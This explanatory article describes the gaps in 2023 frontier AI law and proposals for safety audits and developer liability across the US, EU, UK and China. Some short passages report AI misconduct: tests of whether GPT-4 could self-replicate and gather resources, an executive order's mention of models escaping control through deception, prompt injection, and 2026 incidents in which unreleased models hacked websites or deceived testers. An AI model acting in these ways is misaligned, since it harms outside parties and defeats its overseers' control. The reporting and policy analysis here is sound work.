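# The regulatory gap in frontier AI development in 2023, and the proposals for mandatory safety audits and developer liability

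## Large AI models in 2023 and the calls to regulate them

In 2023, most countries had no law requiring companies to test the world's most capable AI models for severe dangers before releasing them to the public. Researchers, legislators and some of the companies proposed compulsory safety audits and legal liability. A safety audit is a structured check of a developer's models, procedures or safety claims against a stated standard. Liability makes a developer pay for harm that its model causes. By December 2026, Illinois had enacted the first law that requires such audits, and liability bills were before the US Congress.

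Both remedies are aimed at foundation models, which are AI models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses a narrower definition, limited to highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Including models that only could be dangerous matters because many precautions have to be taken before anyone knows what a model can do. According to the paper, the models in use in mid-2023 did not yet appear to be that dangerous, so much of the argument was about the next generation.

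### How companies made and released a model

The best-known foundation models of 2023 were large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in *AI Foundation Models* (2023), describes such a model as a network of fixed calculations that turns inputs into outputs. Engineers break a very large body of text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model predicts which token comes next, and the training software adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, mainly multipliers known as weights, to improve the predictions. For instance, in a sentence about someone who swam across a river to the other bank, a trained model links "bank" to "swam" and "river" and distinguishes it from a bank that holds money, without an engineer having written that link by hand.

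This first stage, pre-training, takes most of the computing power. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that the largest of Meta's Llama 2 models has 70 billion adjustable numbers and learned from 2 trillion tokens. Training it took about 1.7 million hours of processor time, or nearly 200 years on a single chip. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, is the usual measure of scale. A common rule of thumb (six operations per adjustable number per token) puts the largest Llama 2 at roughly 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 that US lawmakers later adopted as a threshold.

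After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably do what a user wants, so developers fine-tune it. They first train it on examples of good answers. People then compare or rate its responses, and the developer uses those ratings to reward some kinds of answer over others, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found that the abilities of its GPT-4 model came mainly from pre-training, while fine-tuning steered how the model used them. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison does so mostly because of fine-tuning, and it may still have the underlying knowledge.

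OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, seven months before GPT-4's release, to look for weaknesses in early versions of the model. In this practice, known as red teaming, testers act as attackers. Some compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about unconventional weapons and found that it could shorten research, in some cases by several hours, although they could not get it to design new biochemical substances. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, ran a preliminary test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet. When a tester asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, an early version offered suggestions, but the released version refused.

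Developers need this stage because they cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities in advance. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's overall accuracy at guessing the next token, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But it reported that some specific capabilities remained hard to predict, and those are the ones that matter for safety.

Companies largely decided for themselves how much to test their models and what to do with the results. Touvron and colleagues report that Meta held back one mid-sized version of Llama 2 because the team had run out of time to red-team it sufficiently. They also caution that the content standards they used to compare its safety with that of rival models probably favoured their own. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it was committed to independent auditing but declined to disclose the model's size, training compute or data, citing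 competition and safety. Outsiders had few means of checking what the companies chose to publish.

Developers released their models in two main ways. OpenAI shared GPT-4's weights only with its partner Microsoft and offered the model as a service through ChatGPT and an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2023), argued that this arrangement let the company watch for misuse and act on it. Meta instead put Llama 2's weights online for anyone to download and use for research and most commercial purposes. This let others inspect the model and spared them the cost of training their own, but a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, and skilled users can remove the safeguards through further training.

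Few companies could afford to work at the frontier. Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that the UK competition regulator had counted about 160 foundation models by September 2023, but the most capable came from OpenAI, Google (including its research arm, Google DeepMind), Anthropic and Meta. In a summary of the *Frontier AI Regulation* paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected the computing for a frontier model to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so that rules for such models would apply only to "the handful of well-resourced companies" that build them.

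### Developers, deployers and users

The developer trains an AI model, the deployer puts it to use in a product or service, and the user is the person who types the question or acts on the answer. The developer and deployer are often different companies, but one company can hold both roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

In an example from Altman's testimony, Ben Whittle, a pool installer with dyslexia, worried about how his emails came across to clients, and one of those clients built a tool on OpenAI's technology that rewrote them in polished English. OpenAI was the developer, the client was the deployer and Whittle was the user. The recipients of the emails had no part in this, but a serious error in a message could have harmed them too. Larger deployers in 2023 included Khan Academy, which was piloting a GPT-4 tutor for schoolchildren, and the bank Morgan Stanley, which used the model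 to search its own research on behalf of its financial advisers.

Each party in the chain knows things that the others do not. A deployer knows that children will use its product, but may know little about how the model came to behave as it does. The developer knows the model but cannot foresee every product built on it. Touvron and colleagues had tested Llama 2 in English and could not cover every situation, so they said that anyone building an application on the model should do their own safety testing. They call these people "developers" as well, a common usage in software that makes discussions of responsibility harder to follow. If something then goes wrong, it may be unclear whose failure it was.

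### Rules before harm and liability after it

Legislators can try to reduce the harm from a product by regulating its maker beforehand or by making the maker pay afterwards. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked for both when he opened a hearing on AI in May 2023. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he wanted companies "to be required to test their systems" and to be held liable when they and their clients cause harm.

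Rules of the first kind apply whether or not anyone is harmed. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) sort the common proposals into four types. Disclosure rules require companies to publish information about their systems, while registration rules require them to give it to a regulator. Licensing forbids an activity, such as training or releasing a model, until an authority approves it. Audit rules require an auditor to verify, before or after release, that a system meets a regulation or standard. A licence can depend on passing an audit, but a legislature can also require audits and let the company decide whether to release the system.

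Tort liability lets people who have been harmed sue those responsible for compensation. The payment comes too late to prevent that harm, but the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care in advance. Blumenthal was referring to this effect when he said that making companies think ahead "can be the most powerful tool of all".

A regulator can write a good testing rule only if it knows which tests are worth doing. Liability leaves that judgement to the developer, who usually knows the model best, but it works only if the injured person can trace the harm to the model, win in court and collect damages. Anderljung and colleagues left open whether liability would supplement regulation of frontier models or could in some contexts replace it.

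### Why a developer may take too little care

Both approaches rest on the same economic argument. A developer collects the revenue from a model and pays to make it safer, but much of the harm from an accident or misuse would fall on other people. Economists call this a negative externality, and a company that ignores it will tend to spend too little on prevention. Anderljung and colleagues give this argument as their reason for wanting guardrails on AI development.

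Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer could spend $10 million on further testing and repairs before releasing a model. This work would reduce the chance that the model causes an accident costing outsiders $1 billion from 3% to 1%. The expected harm (the chance multiplied by the damage) would fall from $30 million to $10 million.

| Expected cost, in millions of dollars | Release now | Test first |
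|---|---|---|
| Testing | 0 | 10 |
| Harm to outsiders | 30 | 10 |
| Total for everyone | 30 | 20 |
| Developer's share if it pays for none of the harm | 0 | 10 |
| Developer's share if it pays for all of the harm | 30 | 20 |

Testing costs $10 million and prevents $20 million of expected harm, so society is $10 million better off with it. But a developer that will never have to pay for the accident saves $10 million by skipping the tests. Full liability makes testing the cheaper choice for the developer, and partial liability may be enough, because the developer will test if it expects to pay for more than half of the damage. A legal duty to test gets the same result whatever the developer expects to pay. If the tests were weaker and cut the chance of an accident only from 3% to 2.5%, however, they would prevent just $5 million of expected harm. Requiring them would then waste $5 million,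 while a fully liable developer would rightly skip them.

In 2023, developers had their own reasons to be careful, including their reputations and the risk of losing customers, and OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. But competition discouraged caution. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified alongside Altman in May, told senators that competition between search engines had led Google's parent company to rush out products and give safety less weight. Useful models also benefit people who never pay the developer, so delaying them harms the public as well. Nobody could fill in the table with real numbers, because nobody knew the probability of a catastrophic accident or how much a given test would lower it.

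### The public events of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, *Fortune*, 14 March 2023). The model scored in around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in around the bottom tenth.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) followed just over a week later. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, dates it 22 March. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They also asked for an auditing and certification system and for "liability for AI-caused harm", though the pause got most of the attention. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, signed on 29 March, according to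 Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. The letter now has more than 31,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's page.

On 16 May Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee with Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, began by playing a recording of his cloned voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. Altman suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for the most capable models, but Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Blumenthal called the loss of jobs perhaps his "biggest nightmare", while Marcus warned of persuasive falsehoods and bad medical advice.

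Two weeks later, on 30 May, the signatories of a single-sentence statement declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, all heads of leading developers, but not Meta's leaders.

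In the United States, leading developers made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. The British government hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The UK government (2023) announced on the first day that 28 countries, including the United States and China, had agreed a declaration together with the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023) recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and assigned their developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. It did not legally require any company to carry out those tests.

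## The rules that applied to large AI models in 2023

Consumer protection, privacy, anti-discrimination and other laws applied to AI companies in 2023, but few rules required developers to do anything before releasing a model. China required a security assessment for many public chatbots, mainly to control their output. In late October President Biden gave the US Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring developers of very large models to report the results of any safety tests, but he did not require them to carry out tests. The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, and the British government had decided against a new statute.

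### United States: the FTC and consumer protection law

The United States had no general law on AI. The nearest thing to a national regulator was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law against most kinds of business. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

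These prohibitions applied to AI developers from the start. A developer that advertised a chatbot as safe for children without any evidence risked a deception case. One that released a product with a known flaw exposing users' payment details could be acting unfairly, even if it had promised nothing about security. But Section 5 does not require companies to test a product or get permission before releasing it, and the agency usually acts after something has gone wrong. The FTC says it can seek remedies including injunctions, restitution and, in some cases, civil penalties. It can also write rules that define particular practices as unfair or deceptive, but it wrote none for foundation models in 2023.

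In July 2023 the FTC opened an inquiry into OpenAI by sending it a civil investigative demand, an order for documents and written answers similar to a subpoena. Such investigations are normally confidential, but the *Washington Post* published what appeared to be part of the demand, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted. According to The Regulatory Review's *OpenAI Investigation Puts AI Companies on Notice* (2023), the 20-page document focused on privacy and data security, and on "reputational harm", the risk that ChatGPT would invent damaging claims about real people. A Georgia radio host had sued OpenAI the month before, alleging that the chatbot had accused him of embezzlement.

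Some of the FTC's questions were ones a safety auditor might ask. *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, lists a request for OpenAI's policies for assessing risk before releasing a new model. The FTC also asked about defences against prompt injection, in which someone feeds a model instructions designed to override its developer's rules. It requested complaints about the dangers that OpenAI had described when it released GPT-4. The firm found the many requests about advertising more striking. Those requests suit the statute, because the FTC could compare what OpenAI told the public with what the company knew, but had no standard for how much testing was enough.

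The Regulatory Review gave the FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook as an example of what such an inquiry can lead to. The settlement imposed a $5 billion penalty and new privacy requirements, but Facebook had violated an earlier FTC order, and a first violation of Section 5 usually carries no civil penalty. The inquiry also met resistance in Congress. A letter to the FTC on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2023) questioned the agency's authority over AI and asked what would lead it to move from reviewing a model's outputs to examining its training data. The FTC does not appear to have announced any outcome.

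How far Section 5 reaches depends partly on who runs the FTC. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency withdrew a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could produce fake product reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the agency now found that Rytr had not violated Section 5 and that the order burdened innovation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency's objection to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". By that reasoning, the FTC could hardly act against a developer just because someone might use its model to build a weapon.

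Less than a year later, the same agency was investigating two of the leading developers over safety. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that it had sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, after incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. The agency wanted records on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the probe had begun that summer. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. The FTC is still using its 2023 powers, so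 it has to show that a company harmed or misled consumers. That may be difficult when the victim of an incident was an outside business that had never used the model.

### United States: other agencies and sector regulators

In April 2023 the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Justice Department's civil rights division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) issued the *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, by Chopra, Clarke and colleagues. The agencies took the position that existing law covers automated systems just as it covers other practices. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books", Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in the FTC's press release.

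The statement gave examples from each agency's work. A lender cannot defend an unlawful credit decision by arguing that its software is too complex to explain. The Fair Housing Act applies to algorithms that screen tenants, and the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to software that assesses job applicants. The FTC's example came closest to a testing requirement, because the agency had warned that deploying AI "before taking steps to assess and mitigate risks" might violate the FTC Act. But according to a closing note, the statement created no new obligations and was not enforceable.

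Most of these examples concerned organisations, such as banks, landlords and employers, that use AI to make decisions about people. They were less relevant to a developer whose general-purpose model a bank later adapted. In January 2025 the EEOC took down its AI guidance, including its copies of joint enforcement statements. National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026) found the pages still missing in March 2026, although the anti-discrimination laws had not changed.

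Some sector regulators controlled products before sale. Companies need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell many kinds of software that diagnose disease or guide treatment. By October 2023 the FDA had authorised almost 700 devices that used AI, none of them powered by a large language model. The FDA reviews a product based on the medical purpose for which a company sells it, so a general chatbot could answer medical questions without clearance as long as its developer did not market it for medical use.

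New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias. This audit is much narrower than a safety audit of a frontier model, and the duty falls on the employer using the tool rather than its developer. Enforcement was weak. The National Law Review reports that the city department responsible received only two complaints in two years. State auditors who looked at 32 employers' websites found at least 17 possible violations that the department had missed.

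### United States: a voluntary framework and company promises

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST divides the work into four functions: govern (deciding who in an organisation is responsible for risk), map (working out how people will use a system and whom it could harm), measure (assessing the risks, through testing among other methods) and manage (dealing with the most serious risks).

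The framework is general enough to apply to both a bank's credit model and a chatbot, so it sets no specific limits for frontier models, such as how much help with a biological weapon would be too much. State laws have since given it some legal weight. According to the National Law Review in March 2026, Colorado's 2024 AI act gives businesses that follow the framework a defence, and Texas law also refers to it.

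The commitments that leading developers made to the White House in July 2023 were more specific about frontier models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights from theft, share information about risks with one another and with governments, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do.

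These promises concerned future conduct, and most covered only models more powerful overall than any already public, which excluded GPT-4. Each company chose its own testers and decided whether the results were good enough for release, and the government did not set up a body to check. If a company publicly promised to test and then did not, the FTC might have been able to treat the promise as deceptive, but the commitments did not specify how much testing was required. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024, and the commitments remained voluntary.

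### United States: Executive Order 14110

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 led to the first binding federal duty aimed specifically at developers of the most capable models, which the order called dual-use foundation models. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as foundation models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks: substantially helping non-experts produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards, and even if it would need easy modifications to gain these abilities.

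The order told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports, within 90 days, from companies that were developing such models or intended to. The companies had to keep the government informed about:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer.

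The order required developers to report test results, but not to run tests. NIST was to write guidance on red-teaming, and developers would then report how their models performed in tests based on it. Until then, they had to report the results of "any" tests they had conducted on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and self-replication, so a company that had not tested for biological weapons had nothing to report about them. The government also could not use the order to stop a release if the results were alarming.

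Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will have dangerous abilities, so the order used computing power as a trigger. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would need about 12 days at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice. No model released by the time of the order is known to have crossed the 10^26 threshold.

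A president cannot create new regulatory powers by executive order, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence. The act includes a power to demand information from companies, and wilfully refusing can bring a fine or up to a year in prison. This made the reporting duty binding without a vote in Congress, but it also helps explain why the duty covered little besides information. The order also could not command independent regulators such as the FTC, and in places it only encouraged them to act.

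The Commerce Department had begun requiring reports by January 2024. That September it proposed a regulation to make them quarterly, but did not finalize it before Biden left office. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. A second Trump order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order. In October 2026, according to Curi, the administration's Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must immediately report and fix safety incidents. That duty begins after an incident, whereas Biden's order sought information while a company was still training its model.

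### European Union

The law that affected AI developers most directly in the EU in 2023 was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018. It also binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. A company needs a legal ground for using personal data, and must assess the impact in writing before any use that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. National authorities enforce these rules and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

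Italy's authority showed that this law could be enforced quickly. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal ground for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models, did not inform the people concerned, and did not check users' ages. A recent data leak had added to the concern. OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later. RTTNews' *U.S. FTC Launches Inquiry Into OpenAI's Compliance With Consumer Protection Laws* reports that, before restoring access, OpenAI agreed to add age checks and to let European users keep their personal information out of training.

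So a European regulator could force a leading developer to withdraw its product within days, without waiting for an AI law. But the Italian authority acted four months after ChatGPT's release, on grounds unrelated to weapons or cyberattacks. A model could satisfy the GDPR and still have severely dangerous abilities. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, which OpenAI contested.

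The AI Act was meant to deal with AI more broadly, but it was still a draft throughout 2023. The European Commission had proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as some social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, including hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider would have to show that the system met these requirements, in most cases through the provider's own assessment.

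This approach did not suit foundation models, which have no single intended use. Under the 2021 text, a company that turned a language model into a hiring tool would have had to comply, while the developer of the underlying model might have had no duties. In late 2022, member states' governments proposed extending some requirements to general-purpose systems that others could put to high-risk uses, but left the details for later.

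The European Parliament went further in the version it adopted on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28. Before putting a foundation model of any size on the market, developers would have had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have had to involve independent experts in evaluating the model, document the risks they could not remove, and register the model in an EU database. This version was only a negotiating position, because the member states also had to agree to the law.

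In November 2023, the French, German and Italian governments argued against binding rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act because they worried about holding back European companies. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead. On the night of 8 December, negotiators reached a provisional deal with two levels of duties. All developers of general-purpose models would have to provide technical documentation, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of models posing "systemic risk" would also have to evaluate and red-team them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

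Under the deal, a model was presumed to pose systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission would enforce the rules through a new AI Office. The act did not become law until August 2024, so none of this bound anyone in 2023. Its duties for general-purpose models, which later guidance extended to external evaluation, took effect a year after that, and the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026.

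### United Kingdom

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to challenge a decision. Regulators did not have to follow the principles, although the government said it might later require them to take the principles into account. The government proposed no new statute or regulator, arguing that legislating too early could burden businesses and that the technology was changing fast.

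Existing law still applied to AI companies. The Information Commissioner enforced Britain's version of the GDPR, and the Competition and Markets Authority, which reviewed the market for foundation models in 2023, enforced competition and consumer law. But neither regulator was responsible for finding out whether a new general-purpose model was dangerous. The white paper acknowledged that no single regulator's powers were likely to cover large language models directly, and said the government would keep monitoring these models.

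By the autumn the government was paying more attention to severe risks. It had set up a task force on frontier AI, and at the Bletchley summit in November it turned this into the AI Safety Institute, a public body with its own researchers to test advanced models. Leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing before and after release. The institute gave the government technical expertise that most regulators lacked, but it had no legal power to obtain a model or delay a release, so developers could legally refuse access.

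The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, continues to test models. The white paper's approach stayed largely in place after a change of government. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill to do so by the end of 2025.

### China

China had the most direct controls on releasing a chatbot. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and six other agencies issued *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The measures took effect on 15 August and bound anyone offering generative AI to the public in mainland China, including companies that built their service on someone else's model. They did not cover research or a company's internal use of a model that the public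 could not access.

Providers had to use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property, protect users' personal information and act against illegal content. Their services' output had to uphold "core socialist values" and could not, for instance, incite people to overthrow the state. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider also had to complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. Officials interpreted this condition broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. Baidu, one of China's largest internet companies, opened its Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August, after receiving approval.

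The final measures were milder than the draft the regulator had published in April. That draft would have required providers to ensure that generated content was true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. The final text instead required them to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and added language about encouraging innovation.

A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment. It lists 31 risks, most of them concerning political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of people's rights. Providers had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers were acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. This was a compulsory test with a pass mark, which neither the United States nor the EU had for language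 models in 2023. But a model could pass by avoiding forbidden subjects, and a pass was weak evidence of whether it could help a skilled attacker.

The regulator can order a provider to correct violations or suspend its service, and other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal data, allow heavier penalties. The measures stayed in force despite their "interim" title, and by the end of 2024 the authorities had registered 302 generative AI services under them.

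### The rules compared

The table sets out the main rules as they stood at the end of 2023.

| Rule | Binding? | Who had to comply | Duty before release | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: FTC Act, Section 5 | Yes | Most businesses | No specific duty | FTC |
| US: medical device law | Yes | Makers of medical products | FDA clearance for many products | FDA |
| US: NIST framework | No | Nobody; any organisation could use it | None; testing advised | None |
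| US: July commitments | No | Companies that signed | Internal and external testing, as a promise | None; possibly the FTC if a promise was deceptive |
| US: Executive Order 14110 | Not yet; reporting due to start by late January 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological data) | Report plans, security measures and any relevant test results | Commerce Department |
| EU: GDPR | Yes | Organisations using the personal data of people in the EU | Impact assessment for high-risk uses of data | National data protection authorities |
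| EU: AI Act | Not yet | Nobody yet | None yet; evaluation of the most powerful models agreed | The Commission, once in force |
| UK: white paper | No | Nobody; guidance for regulators | None | Existing regulators, under their own laws |
| China: interim measures | Yes | Providers of generative AI to the public | Security assessment and algorithm filing for services that could sway opinion | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |

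## Whether those rules left a gap, and for which models

Lina Khan was right that the laws on the books contain no exemption for AI, but it was also true that no US law required a developer to test a frontier model. Both statements hold because people use "regulatory gap" in more than one sense. In general, a gap exists when a company could take a step that would prevent serious harm, and the law does not effectively make the company take it in time. This can happen in three ways:

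- a coverage gap, when no law applies to the company's conduct;
- an enforcement gap, when a law applies but nobody can enforce it, because the authority lacks the information, expertise, money or jurisdiction;
- a timing gap, when a law applies and someone can enforce it, but only after the harm has happened.

Timing gaps are normal and often acceptable. If a budgeting app miscalculates someone's rent, a refund can compensate them, and inspecting every app beforehand would probably cost more than it saved. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to regulate the development of a model only if it could cause harm so serious that "ex post remedies will be insufficient", meaning that no later payment or punishment would be adequate.

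### A test case from September 2023

Suppose that in September 2023 a US company finishes training a language model. Its testers find signs that the model could guide someone without scientific training through making a dangerous pathogen, but their tests are too rough to confirm this or rule it out. The company plans to release the model in two weeks. It could test further, report the finding to the government, delay the release or fix the problem.

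| Step | Legal duty before release | Closest thing to a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Test further | None | The July commitments to the White House, if the company had signed them |
| Report the finding | None | The same commitments; an FTC demand for documents, if the agency already had an inquiry open |
| Delay the release | None | The prospect of FTC action or lawsuits afterwards |
| Fix the problem | None specific to AI | The FTC's ban on unfair practices, if the agency treated release with a known flaw as unfair |

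For the first three steps, this was a coverage gap. President Biden's executive order was still a month away, and it would have changed little. In February 2024, a company in the same position would have had to report its test results only if the model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and the company could still have released the model the next day. Foreign rules would have mattered only if the company offered the model abroad, and China's security assessment mostly covered political and other unlawful content.

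The law did cover some of what the company might do next. If it advertised the model as safe while holding test results that suggested otherwise, it would risk a deception case. The FTC can also act against a practice that is "likely" to cause substantial injury, so in principle it could have gone to court before anyone was hurt. But there was an enforcement gap, because the agency would first have had to find out about the results and nobody was obliged to report them. The timing gap was at its most serious if someone used the model to cause an outbreak, because only then could prosecutors have charged the attacker for it and victims have tried to sue the developer.

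The case also assumes a fairly conscientious company. A less careful one might never have run the tests, and would then have had no worrying results to disclose or explain to a court. Rules that depend on what a company knows can discourage testing unless another rule requires it.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws on frontier models that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted. But new laws can also leave gaps. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the California law did not apply to the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI.

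### The argument for regulating models before release

*Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*, published by Anderljung and colleagues in July 2023, made the fullest case that year that the gap needed filling. It argues that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent the misuse of a model after releasing it, and that capabilities spread quickly to other people. If all three are true, a government that regulates a model only once someone uses it in a hospital or a power station will sometimes act too late. The paper concludes that safety rules should apply during a model's development, at its release and afterwards.

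Its contributors included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although according to a note, not everyone listed endorsed every claim. Critics could reasonably ask whether large developers were helping to design rules that suited them. This concern is a reason to examine the premises closely, but it does not show that they are false.

### Whether dangerous capabilities arise unexpectedly

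As developers use more computing power and data, a language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly, but specific skills can improve abruptly. Anderljung and colleagues report, for example, that models performed poorly at modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi until they reached a certain scale, then improved quickly. A developer planning a larger model therefore cannot be sure whether the model will be able to design a toxin.

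Testing the finished model helps, but nobody can test every task, and users find abilities that the developer missed. Asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and connecting it to a search engine or calculator can make it more capable without changing its weights. The paper quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that "you have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do.

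In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disputed the evidence for sudden jumps in model abilities, calling them a "mirage" that results from how researchers score the tests. If a test requires a five-digit answer and gives credit only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores about 3% (0.5^5). At 80% accuracy per digit the score is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. The underlying skill has improved steadily, but the final score alone makes it look as if the model suddenly learned arithmetic.

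Anderljung and colleagues reply that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. People care whether a self-driving car crashes, not how close it came to avoiding one. They add that researchers often do not know in advance which gradual measure will predict success. An answer could be "less wrong" because it is numerically closer to the right one or because it contains only one mistaken step, and the two measures may lead to different forecasts. Their reply seems right for regulation, because a regulator needs to know whether forecasts are reliable, whatever the shape of the curve. But if researchers did find measures that reliably predicted dangerous skills, the premise would be much weaker.

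Later testing supports the claim that dangerous abilities can go undetected more than the claim that they appear suddenly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could complete it until the testers allowed at least 30 million tokens. A tester who set a lower limit would have concluded that the models lacked an ability they already had.

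Another objection is that the premise concerns the wrong dangers. Anderljung and colleagues themselves thought no model in use in 2023 posed the severe risks they described, while people were already complaining of biased software and invented accusations. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran a series of expert workshops on the subject that summer, acknowledged that discrimination, disinformation and job losses do not come mainly from the most advanced systems. Regulating only frontier models would neglect those harms.

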